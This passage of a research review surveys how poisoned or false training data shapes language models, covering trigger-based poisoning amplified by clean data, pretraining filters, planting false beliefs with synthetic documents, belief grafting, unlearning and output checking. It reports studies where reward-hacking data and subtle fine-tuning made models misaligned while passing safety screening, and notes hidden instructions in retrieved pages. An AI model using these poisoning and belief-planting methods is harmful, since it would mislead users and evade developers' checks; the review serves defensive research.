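L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
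- a and c measure how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. The trigger is the less prominent feature, so c is much larger than a.

The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

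Researchers got a similar result with 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers and 100,000 ordinary ones. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German had written the poisoned lists for Michael. They contained no German words, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. After the researchers added the ordinary lists, the model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean data, led to German answers at most 4 percent of the time, so the extra training doesn't explain the change.

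The effect also extends to harmful behavior, though it was weaker. The researchers used examples in which a model games the grading of its work, each with an instruction to do so. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate hardly changed under a normal instruction. Replacing the clean answers with math problems removed the effect, and replacing them with general instructions reduced the rate to 9.7 percent.

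Clean data strengthened the poison most when it most resembled a correction. In the bird experiment, the old style appeared most often when the clean examples gave the modern names of the same species that were in the poison. Liu and colleagues' work on algebra fits this pattern, because correct solutions there also taught a model where to avoid a mistake without removing the mistake.

Clean data does this only when the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the model never answered in German. They also describe earlier experiments by others in which clean data nearly eliminated a planted trait or had no effect on it. Their own language experiments used two small models and only fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens in pretraining. It plausibly could, because false claims on the web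 often come with distinguishing features, such as a website's name or a writing style. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

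## What does filtering the training data fix?

Filtering can keep a model from learning a subject, so developers can use it to create a gap on purpose. Its value against contamination is less certain. To remove a falsehood, a filter has to distinguish documents that endorse it from documents that refute it, though both use much the same words. Filtering also seems to work better on precise facts than on general habits such as abusive language. In some experiments, models that had seen some bad text were easier to correct afterward than models that had seen almost none.

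### Making a model ignorant

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep models ignorant of some areas of biology that people could misuse. The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the researchers used a language model to extract terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, then kept those that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and passed without further checks. The rest counted as suspect.

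The list caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents in two tests, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. A second stage could correct this by running the flagged documents through a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, and putting those it labeled harmless back in the corpus. Together, the two stages added less than 1 percent to the computation required for training.

The strongest filter used no classifier and removed everything the list flagged, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

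| Training text | Unwanted knowledge, all options shown | Unwanted knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
|--|--|--|--|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Each question about the unwanted topics had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. A model that sees the options side by side can sometimes pick the right one from clues such as the answer's length. In the second test, the researchers hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, while their general ability hardly changed.

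The filtered models lacked the facts but could still reason with them when a passage in the prompt supplied them. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly reversed the effects of a method that suppresses knowledge in a model that has already been trained.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a similar result by removing medical content, and found that filtering worked better on larger models. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to about a 30th.

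The models without medical knowledge still answered medical questions. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another warned that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The filter had removed true text, and the models filled the gap with falsehoods that nobody had put in the training text, much as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' proof.

This kind of gap may be easier to manage than an ordinary one. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions, the model that had never seen medical words declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. It probably only had to detect unfamiliar words. But the model trained without whole medical documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

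Both filters selected text by subject, whether or not it was true. The experiments are therefore good evidence that developers can create a gap, but not that they can remove a falsehood and keep the truth about the same subject.

### Adding false documents to a gap

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make a filtered model more ignorant by teaching it falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the papers on the unwanted topics. One version changed names, numbers and other advanced details so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced most of the content with a jumble of high school cell biology. They then mixed the false papers into the last phase of training.

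Adding false papers to the training data did not improve on filtering alone. The false papers may have slightly slowed the models' learning when they later trained on real ones. But they also often raised the models' scores for unwanted knowledge, which is odd because a false paper can't teach the correct answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two explanations. The false papers still read like biology, so training on them may have taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit clues in the test. And because Claude rewrote each paper separately, the errors probably didn't form a coherent account that a model could believe.

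The second explanation fits Xu and colleagues' finding that false text produces more confident errors when it repeats one wrong answer than when it gives many. If two papers give a protein different wrong names, a model has no single falsehood to learn. Anthropic had already changed models' beliefs with false documents, so the failure is probably due to how these documents were written and tested. The failure still suggests that false text has to be consistent to turn a gap into a false belief.

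### Do models need to see bad text?

If a model never sees abusive text, it may not learn to recognize abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with one billion parameters on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, then tried several ways of making the models less abusive. The table gives average toxicity on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

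| Correction after pretraining | Web text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|--|--|--|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes, here to push it away from abusive language. Adding 4chan text to the training data made the uncorrected model worse but made every correction more effective. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text exceeded 10 percent of the data.

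Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so some of their representations must overlap. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in training overlapped heavily with others, but less so as it became more common. If abuse works the same way, a model that has seen more of it can represent it more distinctly, and steering can then reduce it without disturbing much else.

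Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removing harmful text with rewriting it. They scored web pages for safety, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Training text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|--|--|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
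| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Examples of refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. The rewritten pages kept difficult subjects but explained them. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism.

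These results seem to contradict the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. When they tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, they found that filtering gave little protection and made the model more likely to comply with some harmful prompts.

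Rathi and Radford offer a reason for the difference. A medical filter removes medical words, so a model can recognize the missing subject by its unfamiliar vocabulary. An abuse filter leaves most of the words used in abuse in the corpus, because they also appear in harmless text, but removes the contexts that would teach a model when they are abusive.

However, filtering can reduce some tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most text about AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, on the theory that models learn to behave like the dangerous AI in stories. They gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Before any fine-tuning, filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices, those that put an AI's own aims first, from 45 to 31 percent.

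Adding good examples worked better than filtering. Tice and colleagues kept the original text and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the corpus. Misaligned choices fell to 9 percent on scenarios the documents covered. On other scenarios, they fell from 40 to 6 percent, compared with 22 percent for filtering. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised misaligned choices on the covered scenarios to 51 percent. But after fine-tuning, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, which fits Li and colleagues' theory.

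The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is therefore useful, but O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering can't change tendencies at all. The distinction also suggests that, for contaminated mindware, filtering might help more with specific false claims than with bad rules about whom to trust. A specific false claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, resembles precise knowledge because a model learns it from a limited set of documents. A bad rule about whom to trust is more like a tendency, since a model could pick it up from many documents that never state it.

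Even with a specific claim, developers usually want the model to reject it, and not having learned the claim isn't enough for that. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models readily used the accurate passages they were given, but a model that has never encountered a myth or its refutation might accept a false passage just as readily. Knowing the refutation doesn't fully protect a model either. Most of the models in Koopman and Zuccon's study followed passages that defended myths the models could refute.

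### What a filter for falsehoods would need

A keyword list can find documents about vaccines and autism, but it can't separate those that support a link from those that don't. Jia and colleagues' audit of the Dolma corpus put the supporting ratio for the claim that vaccines cause autism at 31 percent, so removing every document that matches the list would also remove many that don't support the claim. The table applies two hypothetical filters to the audit's estimates.

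| | Documents that endorse the claim | Documents that oppose it | Supporting ratio |
|--|--|--|--|
| No filter | 46,000 | 102,000 | 31% |
| Removes 98% of documents on the subject | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |
| Removes 90% of endorsing and 10% of opposing documents | 4,600 | 92,000 | 5% |

The first filter removes slightly more false text than the second, but it also removes nearly all the refutations, leaving the ratio of the two unchanged. If models' answers follow the mix of true and false text, as they did in Churina and colleagues' experiment, the second filter should do more to prevent the false belief, even though it leaves five times as many false documents.

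The second filter would help less with an obscure claim. Only about 330 Dolma documents endorse magnets as a treatment for arthritis, and about 170 oppose them. Removing 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second would lower the share that endorse magnets from 66 to 18 percent. But fewer than 200 documents would remain, perhaps too few for a model to learn the refutation. In that case the filter would replace contamination with a gap, and developers would also have to add reliable text.

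Rewriting false pages could avoid that loss. A page that endorses magnets could become one that states the claim and explains why the evidence doesn't support it. Maini and colleagues rewrote pages to make them safer, so their results don't show whether rewriting would work for falsehoods. The model doing the rewriting could also introduce new errors.

Either approach depends on judging the truth of hundreds of millions of documents. One shortcut is to judge the source instead of each document. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two public lists into credibility ratings for 2,672 websites, and uses the lower rating where the lists disagree. A filter based on these ratings would delete accurate pages from poorly rated sites and keep false pages from unlisted ones. One of the lists also covers satire and biased sites, whose content isn't necessarily false. According to Guan, Ashkinaze and colleagues see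 a core limitation in rating whole sources, because a source's credibility depends on the claim.

Another option is to have a model read each text. *TRACE* (2025) presents a small model that scores a text's reliability from 0.1 to 1. Its developers kept the sources in the training and test sets separate so that it couldn't just memorize which ones were reliable. The criteria in its instructions include factual accuracy, logical coherence and the number of alternative viewpoints. The last criterion could favor an article that gives a debunked theory equal space over one that just reports the evidence. A model can also judge accuracy only by what it has learned or can look up, so it may approve a popular falsehood that it has learned.

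Disputed questions have no agreed answer for a filter to enforce. Deleting the minority view would make a model more certain than the evidence justifies, and would do lasting harm if the minority turned out to be right. Keeping each view in proportion to its support among experts would be more sensible, but someone would have to estimate that support for every question.

Checking documents one at a time may also miss what a model learns from them together or by implication. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

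### Testing a filter for truth

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes close to directly testing filtering for truth, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It compares training on verified factual text with training on text the model wrote itself. The most accurate models were often trained on the model's own text, after the researchers filtered it by the model's own judgment of what was true. Filtering this way worked better than keeping only the statements that verified text supported, and the improvement carried over to all three subjects tested.

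The result is less strange given that Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, even when the facts are true. A filter based on the model's own judgment probably removes many unfamiliar statements. But it is a poor defense against contamination because it would keep any falsehood the model already believes.

Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment gives a rough idea of what a perfect filter could achieve. The model rarely produced the false story about arson arrests after training on either neutral text or corrected posts, so removing the falsehood worked about as well as correcting it, at least for this one story in this one model.

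Tian and Rizoiu also found that false training text can affect a model's decisions even when the model states the relevant facts correctly if asked directly. A model trained on filtered data could therefore answer direct questions correctly and still have some of this damage, so a fair test of the filter would also include tasks that depend on the disputed fact.

Tests of general quality filters can't settle whether filtering reduces false beliefs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computation, models trained on raw web text will overtake models trained on filtered text. For some filters, this would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used for one model. But these projections concern general performance, and a model could perform well overall while repeating popular myths more often.

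### Labeling sources instead of deleting them

Developers could keep doubtful text and tell the model where it came from. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how models judge information in a prompt, models usually learn from text with no record of its source. So they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Models can learn to favor a labeled source if the training data contains evidence that it is reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned a model on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The training text also included unsourced descriptions, which agreed with TechNews more often. The model learned to give TechNews's answer when the two outlets disagreed. A real corpus rarely provides such clear evidence, and if most unlabeled text repeats a popular mistake, the same process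 could train a model to favor the wrong source.

Labels also make pretraining more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned more from the same amount of text when each document came with the name of its website. Labels that named only a document's topic worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes at least partly from grouping similar documents. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the full web address helped more than the website's name alone, and the rest of an address usually indicates the topic. Models may also have learned to give more weight to useful sources, but both papers measured general performance, so they don't show that source labels make models more truthful.

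Maini and colleagues found more direct evidence that labels can limit the effects of harmful text. During pretraining, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model generated text, they discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The model complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20 percent for the best training mixture without tags. When they used the tags only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30 percent, so the timing seems to matter. A tag for false claims might work the same way, but somebody would still have to decide which claims are false.

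Li and colleagues' comparisons are less encouraging. Two methods that label training text by its toxicity cut the model's toxicity from 41 to 22 and 19 on one test, but only from 31 to 28 and 30 on another.

Labels could also backfire in the way Clarke and colleagues describe. If false claims always come with a particular label and true ones never do, a model may learn to produce falsehoods when it sees that label. Leaving the label out of ordinary prompts would prevent this most of the time, but if the label is a website's name, a user could easily mention it. Clarke and colleagues themselves suggest removing such features, which is the opposite of labeling text.

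## Can a false belief be corrected after training?

Developers can change what a model believes after training. The most effective method so far is to replace the false belief with a new one by fine-tuning the model on thousands of generated documents that all treat the new claim as true. A prompt or an outside check can keep a falsehood out of the model's answers, but the model still holds it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that planted a falsehood in a model that knew the truth. Correcting a falsehood that a model absorbed from its training text is a different task, and the closest test of it had mixed results.

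| Method | What it changes | Effect on a false belief |
|--|--|--|
| Stating the truth in the prompt | One conversation | Hides it |
| Editing weights | The internal numbers tied to one fact | Replaces single statements, rarely the whole belief |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Internal numbers throughout the model | Often replaces it |
| Unlearning | The numbers that bad data influenced | May remove it, but doesn't supply the truth |
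| Checking against a trusted source | The model's output | Hides it |

### Three tests of belief depth

A corrected model that gives the right answer may have changed its belief or only its answer to that question. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two with three tests of belief depth, which is how closely a planted claim resembles something the model learned in pretraining.

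The first test is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. One planted claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

The second test is whether the model keeps asserting the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

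The third test uses probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts were of four types:

| Type | Example | What it contradicts |
|--|--|--|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing the model has learned |
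| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Particular reports in the training data |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences.

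### Prompts

Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts to plant a fact, and used the one that worked best. The prompted models applied most of the claims in related tasks, so they passed the first test. But they often gave up the claims when challenged, which suggests they had been following the prompt without believing the claims.

A correction in the prompt may hold up better, because the model has often learned information that supports it, as most models had in Koopman and Zuccon's study of psychological myths. But the correction affects only one conversation, and the model starts the next one with the old belief.

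### Weight editing

Weight editing changes the weights (internal numbers) that link two things in a model. For example, an edit can make the model connect France with Rome instead of Paris. Slocum and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit, which treats part of the model as a lookup table. AlphaEdit records the model's internal activity at the last word of the subject ("France") and changes the table so that this activity retrieves the new answer ("Rome").

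The researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and edited them into the models one by one. The edited models often learned one aspect of a fact but did poorly on all three tests. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

This was a hard test because the method was meant for simple associations. When the subject is a long phrase, the activity at its last word also reflects the rest of the sentence, so the edit attaches to the wrong thing. Editing may still be enough for an isolated fact, such as a country's capital, but a misconception about vaccines involves many connected claims, and changing one leaves the others in place.

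Edits may also not last. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning can undo them, especially when the new answer is a rare term. The model then often gives a more common word of a similar kind instead of returning to its original answer. A correction that replaces a popular mistake with an unfamiliar technical term may therefore be particularly likely to be lost.

### Synthetic documents

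For synthetic document fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues had a language model list types of document in which the claim might appear, such as news articles and textbooks, and then write and revise 40,000 documents. They fine-tuned Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document but didn't train Llama to produce it. The web pages and the marker made Llama less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

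This method did well on the first two tests for every type of fact except the egregious ones. Telling the model to answer from first principles weakened its belief only slightly. In debates, the models often argued back and cited details from the invented documents.

More time to think didn't help either. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their ways of lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. Once, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

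Belief in egregious claims was less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity did not consistently believe it. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Probes trained on general true and false statements mostly classed the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes specifically to separate true from false. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the training data ends and three of the five earlier events.

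A model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

### What the documents need

Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well. But for one egregious claim, using only 2,000 documents with the same amount of training lowered the share of answers that fit the claim from 80 to 50 percent.

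When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents from more kinds of prompts, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the claim much more in related tasks. A lack of variety may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models learned to name false capitals but rarely acted on them. The false statements followed only five sentence patterns, at least in the experiments on smaller Qwen models.

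Documents that cited well-known people and institutions produced about as much belief as those that cited invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests. These results are consistent with *Taken out of context*, in which a model learned to favor the more reliable of two outlets, because the training data there contained evidence of reliability. Slocum and colleagues changed only the names and the style.

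Warnings also did surprisingly little. In one version, each document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the original model could recognize the documents as false when asked. This casts doubt on proposals to keep doubtful text in a training corpus and label it. However, everything after the warning supported the claim, so the result is weak evidence about articles that refute a claim throughout.

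One kind of label did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, apparently because it had only learned to pretend.

### Do falsehoods take hold more easily in a gap?

If gaps make models vulnerable to false beliefs, claims about events after the training data ends should be the easiest to plant, because nothing the model has learned contradicts them. The stricter probes missed every one of these claims, which supports this prediction. But the models also defended most of the claims about earlier events and most of the subtle falsehoods. Conflict with basic science mattered much more than conflict with a few news reports.

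The comparison is also an imperfect test of gaps. The researchers chose surprising events for the first type, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the planted falsehood was often that the event hadn't happened. The model tended to favor that falsehood before any fine-tuning.

A better predictor was the probability the original model assigned to the falsehood when choosing between it and the truth. This accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests. A gap probably helps a falsehood take hold, but only if the model already assigns that falsehood a reasonable probability.

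A true correction has an advantage over a planted falsehood because it usually fits the rest of what the model has learned. But a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may assign the truth a low probability, which could make the correction harder to instill. Slocum and colleagues' experiments can't show which effect matters more.

### Correcting a falsehood learned in training

Tian and Rizoiu come closest to testing a correction. They trained a Qwen model on false capitals, then on the true ones. Afterward, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. They also had it play the guessing game, in which a fixed rule picks one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers.

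| | Right city chosen in the game |
|--|--|
| Random choice | 12.5% |
| Trained on false capitals, then corrected | 10.8% |
| Trained on true capitals, then given the same correction | 88.4% |

The model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It said "true" to about half of the questions, whether or not that was the right answer. The rule picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the correction had removed the false belief. It had also restored the right answer to a direct question, but the model could not use that answer in the game.

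The damage was much smaller when Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. The model's accuracy in the game was then 88.8 percent before the correction and 82.7 percent after it, and did not differ consistently from that of models that had never been trained on the false statements. This mix of true and false statements is closer to what a model encounters when trained on the web.

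These results come from one model and three training runs of each kind. In similar tests, Llama and Gemma models got worse at the game after the corrective training even if they had never seen a false capital, so the false training can't be the whole explanation. The false statements were also planted and repetitive. A useful follow-up would be to train the model on thousands of varied documents about the true capitals and see whether this restores its decisions as well as its answers.

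A falsehood can also seem to fade without any correction. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the false bushfire posts how many people the police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. The true number is 24. The models answered 183, the false number, in 22 of 48 replies partway through training and in only 3 by the end. But most of the earlier replies of 183 had changed to 133. When the researchers used the replies to judge whether the number was above 50 or above 100, the wrong judgments rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also produced 68 wrong judgments, so the posts explain only part of the error.

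### Answers that a model doesn't believe

Training a model to state something it still disbelieves may make it misaligned on other topics. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect but harmless answers to math problems, then asked it general questions unrelated to math. The model gave misaligned replies 4 percent of the time after training on slightly wrong answers, and more than 60 percent of the time after training on the most absurd ones.

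They then trained Qwen on false versions of 12 news events, using two methods to generate the training answers. In the first, the answers came from a model told to assert the false version. In the second, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Both methods taught Qwen to state the falsehood, but the story method led to fewer misaligned replies for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained by the first method, misalignment was highest where a probe showed that the model still represented the true version as true (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions). Harmful-text filters flagged almost none of the training data.

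A true correction also contradicts what a misinformed model believes, so a badly designed correction might have the same effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only falsehoods, and their results for single events are correlations. Still, they have good reason to recommend that developers check that a model believes an update as well as that it can repeat it.

### Belief grafting

Synthetic documents can damage a model in other ways. Developers usually train a model on them after it has learned to act as an assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that this makes the model worse at telling fact from fiction. After they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about invented companies and other things, it gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent.

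Their solution, called grafting, is to train an earlier version of the model and transfer the result. They fine-tune the base model on the documents and record how much each weight changes. They then add those changes to the weights of the finished model:

grafted model = finished model + (base model after the documents − base model)

Nutter and colleagues tested this with five false claims. The table gives average scores out of 100. Ability covers knowledge, following instructions and using software tools. The next column shows how much more likely the model considers real things to exist than made-up ones. The last column measures how firm and consistent the model's preferences are.

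| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the claims | Ability | Real versus made-up | Firmness of preferences |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| Documents applied to the finished model | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Grafted | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

The grafted model held the claims almost as strongly, with little other damage. Stopping the usual training early produced about the same strength of belief but still caused the damage, so changing the model less doesn't by itself explain why grafting did less damage.

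However, grafting can weaken the behavior developers want. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues used documents to give Llama 3.3 70B habits such as promoting itself. The grafted models believed in the invented companies and people in the documents at least as strongly as the directly trained models did. But they scored 43 out of 100 for showing the habit, compared with 75 for the directly trained models and 27 for the original model. Grafting also requires access to the base model, which the developers of the strongest models don't release.

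Nutter and colleagues tried a simpler precaution, the marker that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents. It removed most of the confusion about what is real, but again weakened the intended behavior.

### Unlearning when only some of the bad data is known

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most thorough way is to delete that data and retrain the model from scratch. But developers who discover false text in a corpus have usually found only some of it, and the retrained model will learn the same falsehood from the rest. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the bad data developers need to find, using image classifiers rather than language models.

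In one test, researchers added a small white patch to 1 percent of the training images and gave those images the same wrong label. The program learned to give that label to any image with the patch. Retraining from scratch didn't help unless they had identified at least 80 percent of the altered images.

Another method worked with only 10 percent of the bad images identified. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad images than for the rest. But it lowered the program's accuracy on other images, by about 9 points on one set and 3 on another.

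The same method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two categories, such as cats and dogs. They found that a few weights had an outsized influence on the response to the patch, while the confusion between categories was spread across many. A popular misconception appears in many kinds of text, so it may also be spread across many weights, though only tests on language models could confirm this.

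*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that retraining is not the ideal here, because altered data may remain in the corpus undetected. Finding all of it would be hard for a claim such as that vaccines are linked to autism, which Jia and colleagues found endorsed in tens of thousands of documents in their audit.

Successful unlearning also doesn't teach a model what is true. Goel and colleagues found that pushing a model away from the wrong label worked well on medical scans with only two possible labels, because the only alternative was the right one. Most questions have many wrong answers, so a model that has unlearned a false cause of autism may have a gap, which it could fill with another guess. Like a person who has heard only a retraction, it still needs the correct explanation.

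### Checking against a trusted source

Developers can also leave a false belief in the model and catch the false statements it produces. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), in which Alber and colleagues put vaccine misinformation into a training corpus, presents a method that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of fixed relationships such as which drug treats which disease.

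According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful responses, and about four-fifths of the responses it flagged were harmful. If 100 of 1,000 responses were harmful, it would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag a little over 20 others. The check is a useful safeguard, but the model would still produce the falsehoods, and about 8 harmful responses would reach users.

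A model can look up a source before it answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, giving models relevant passages corrected most of their confident errors. This may work less well on deeply held beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' models argued with Claude when it pointed out contradictions.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical databases, but warns that a retrieved web page or clinical note can contain hidden instructions that change what a model does. It considers this danger often more pressing than false training data for systems that retrieve documents. Neither a database nor a search can correct a claim that no reliable source has covered.
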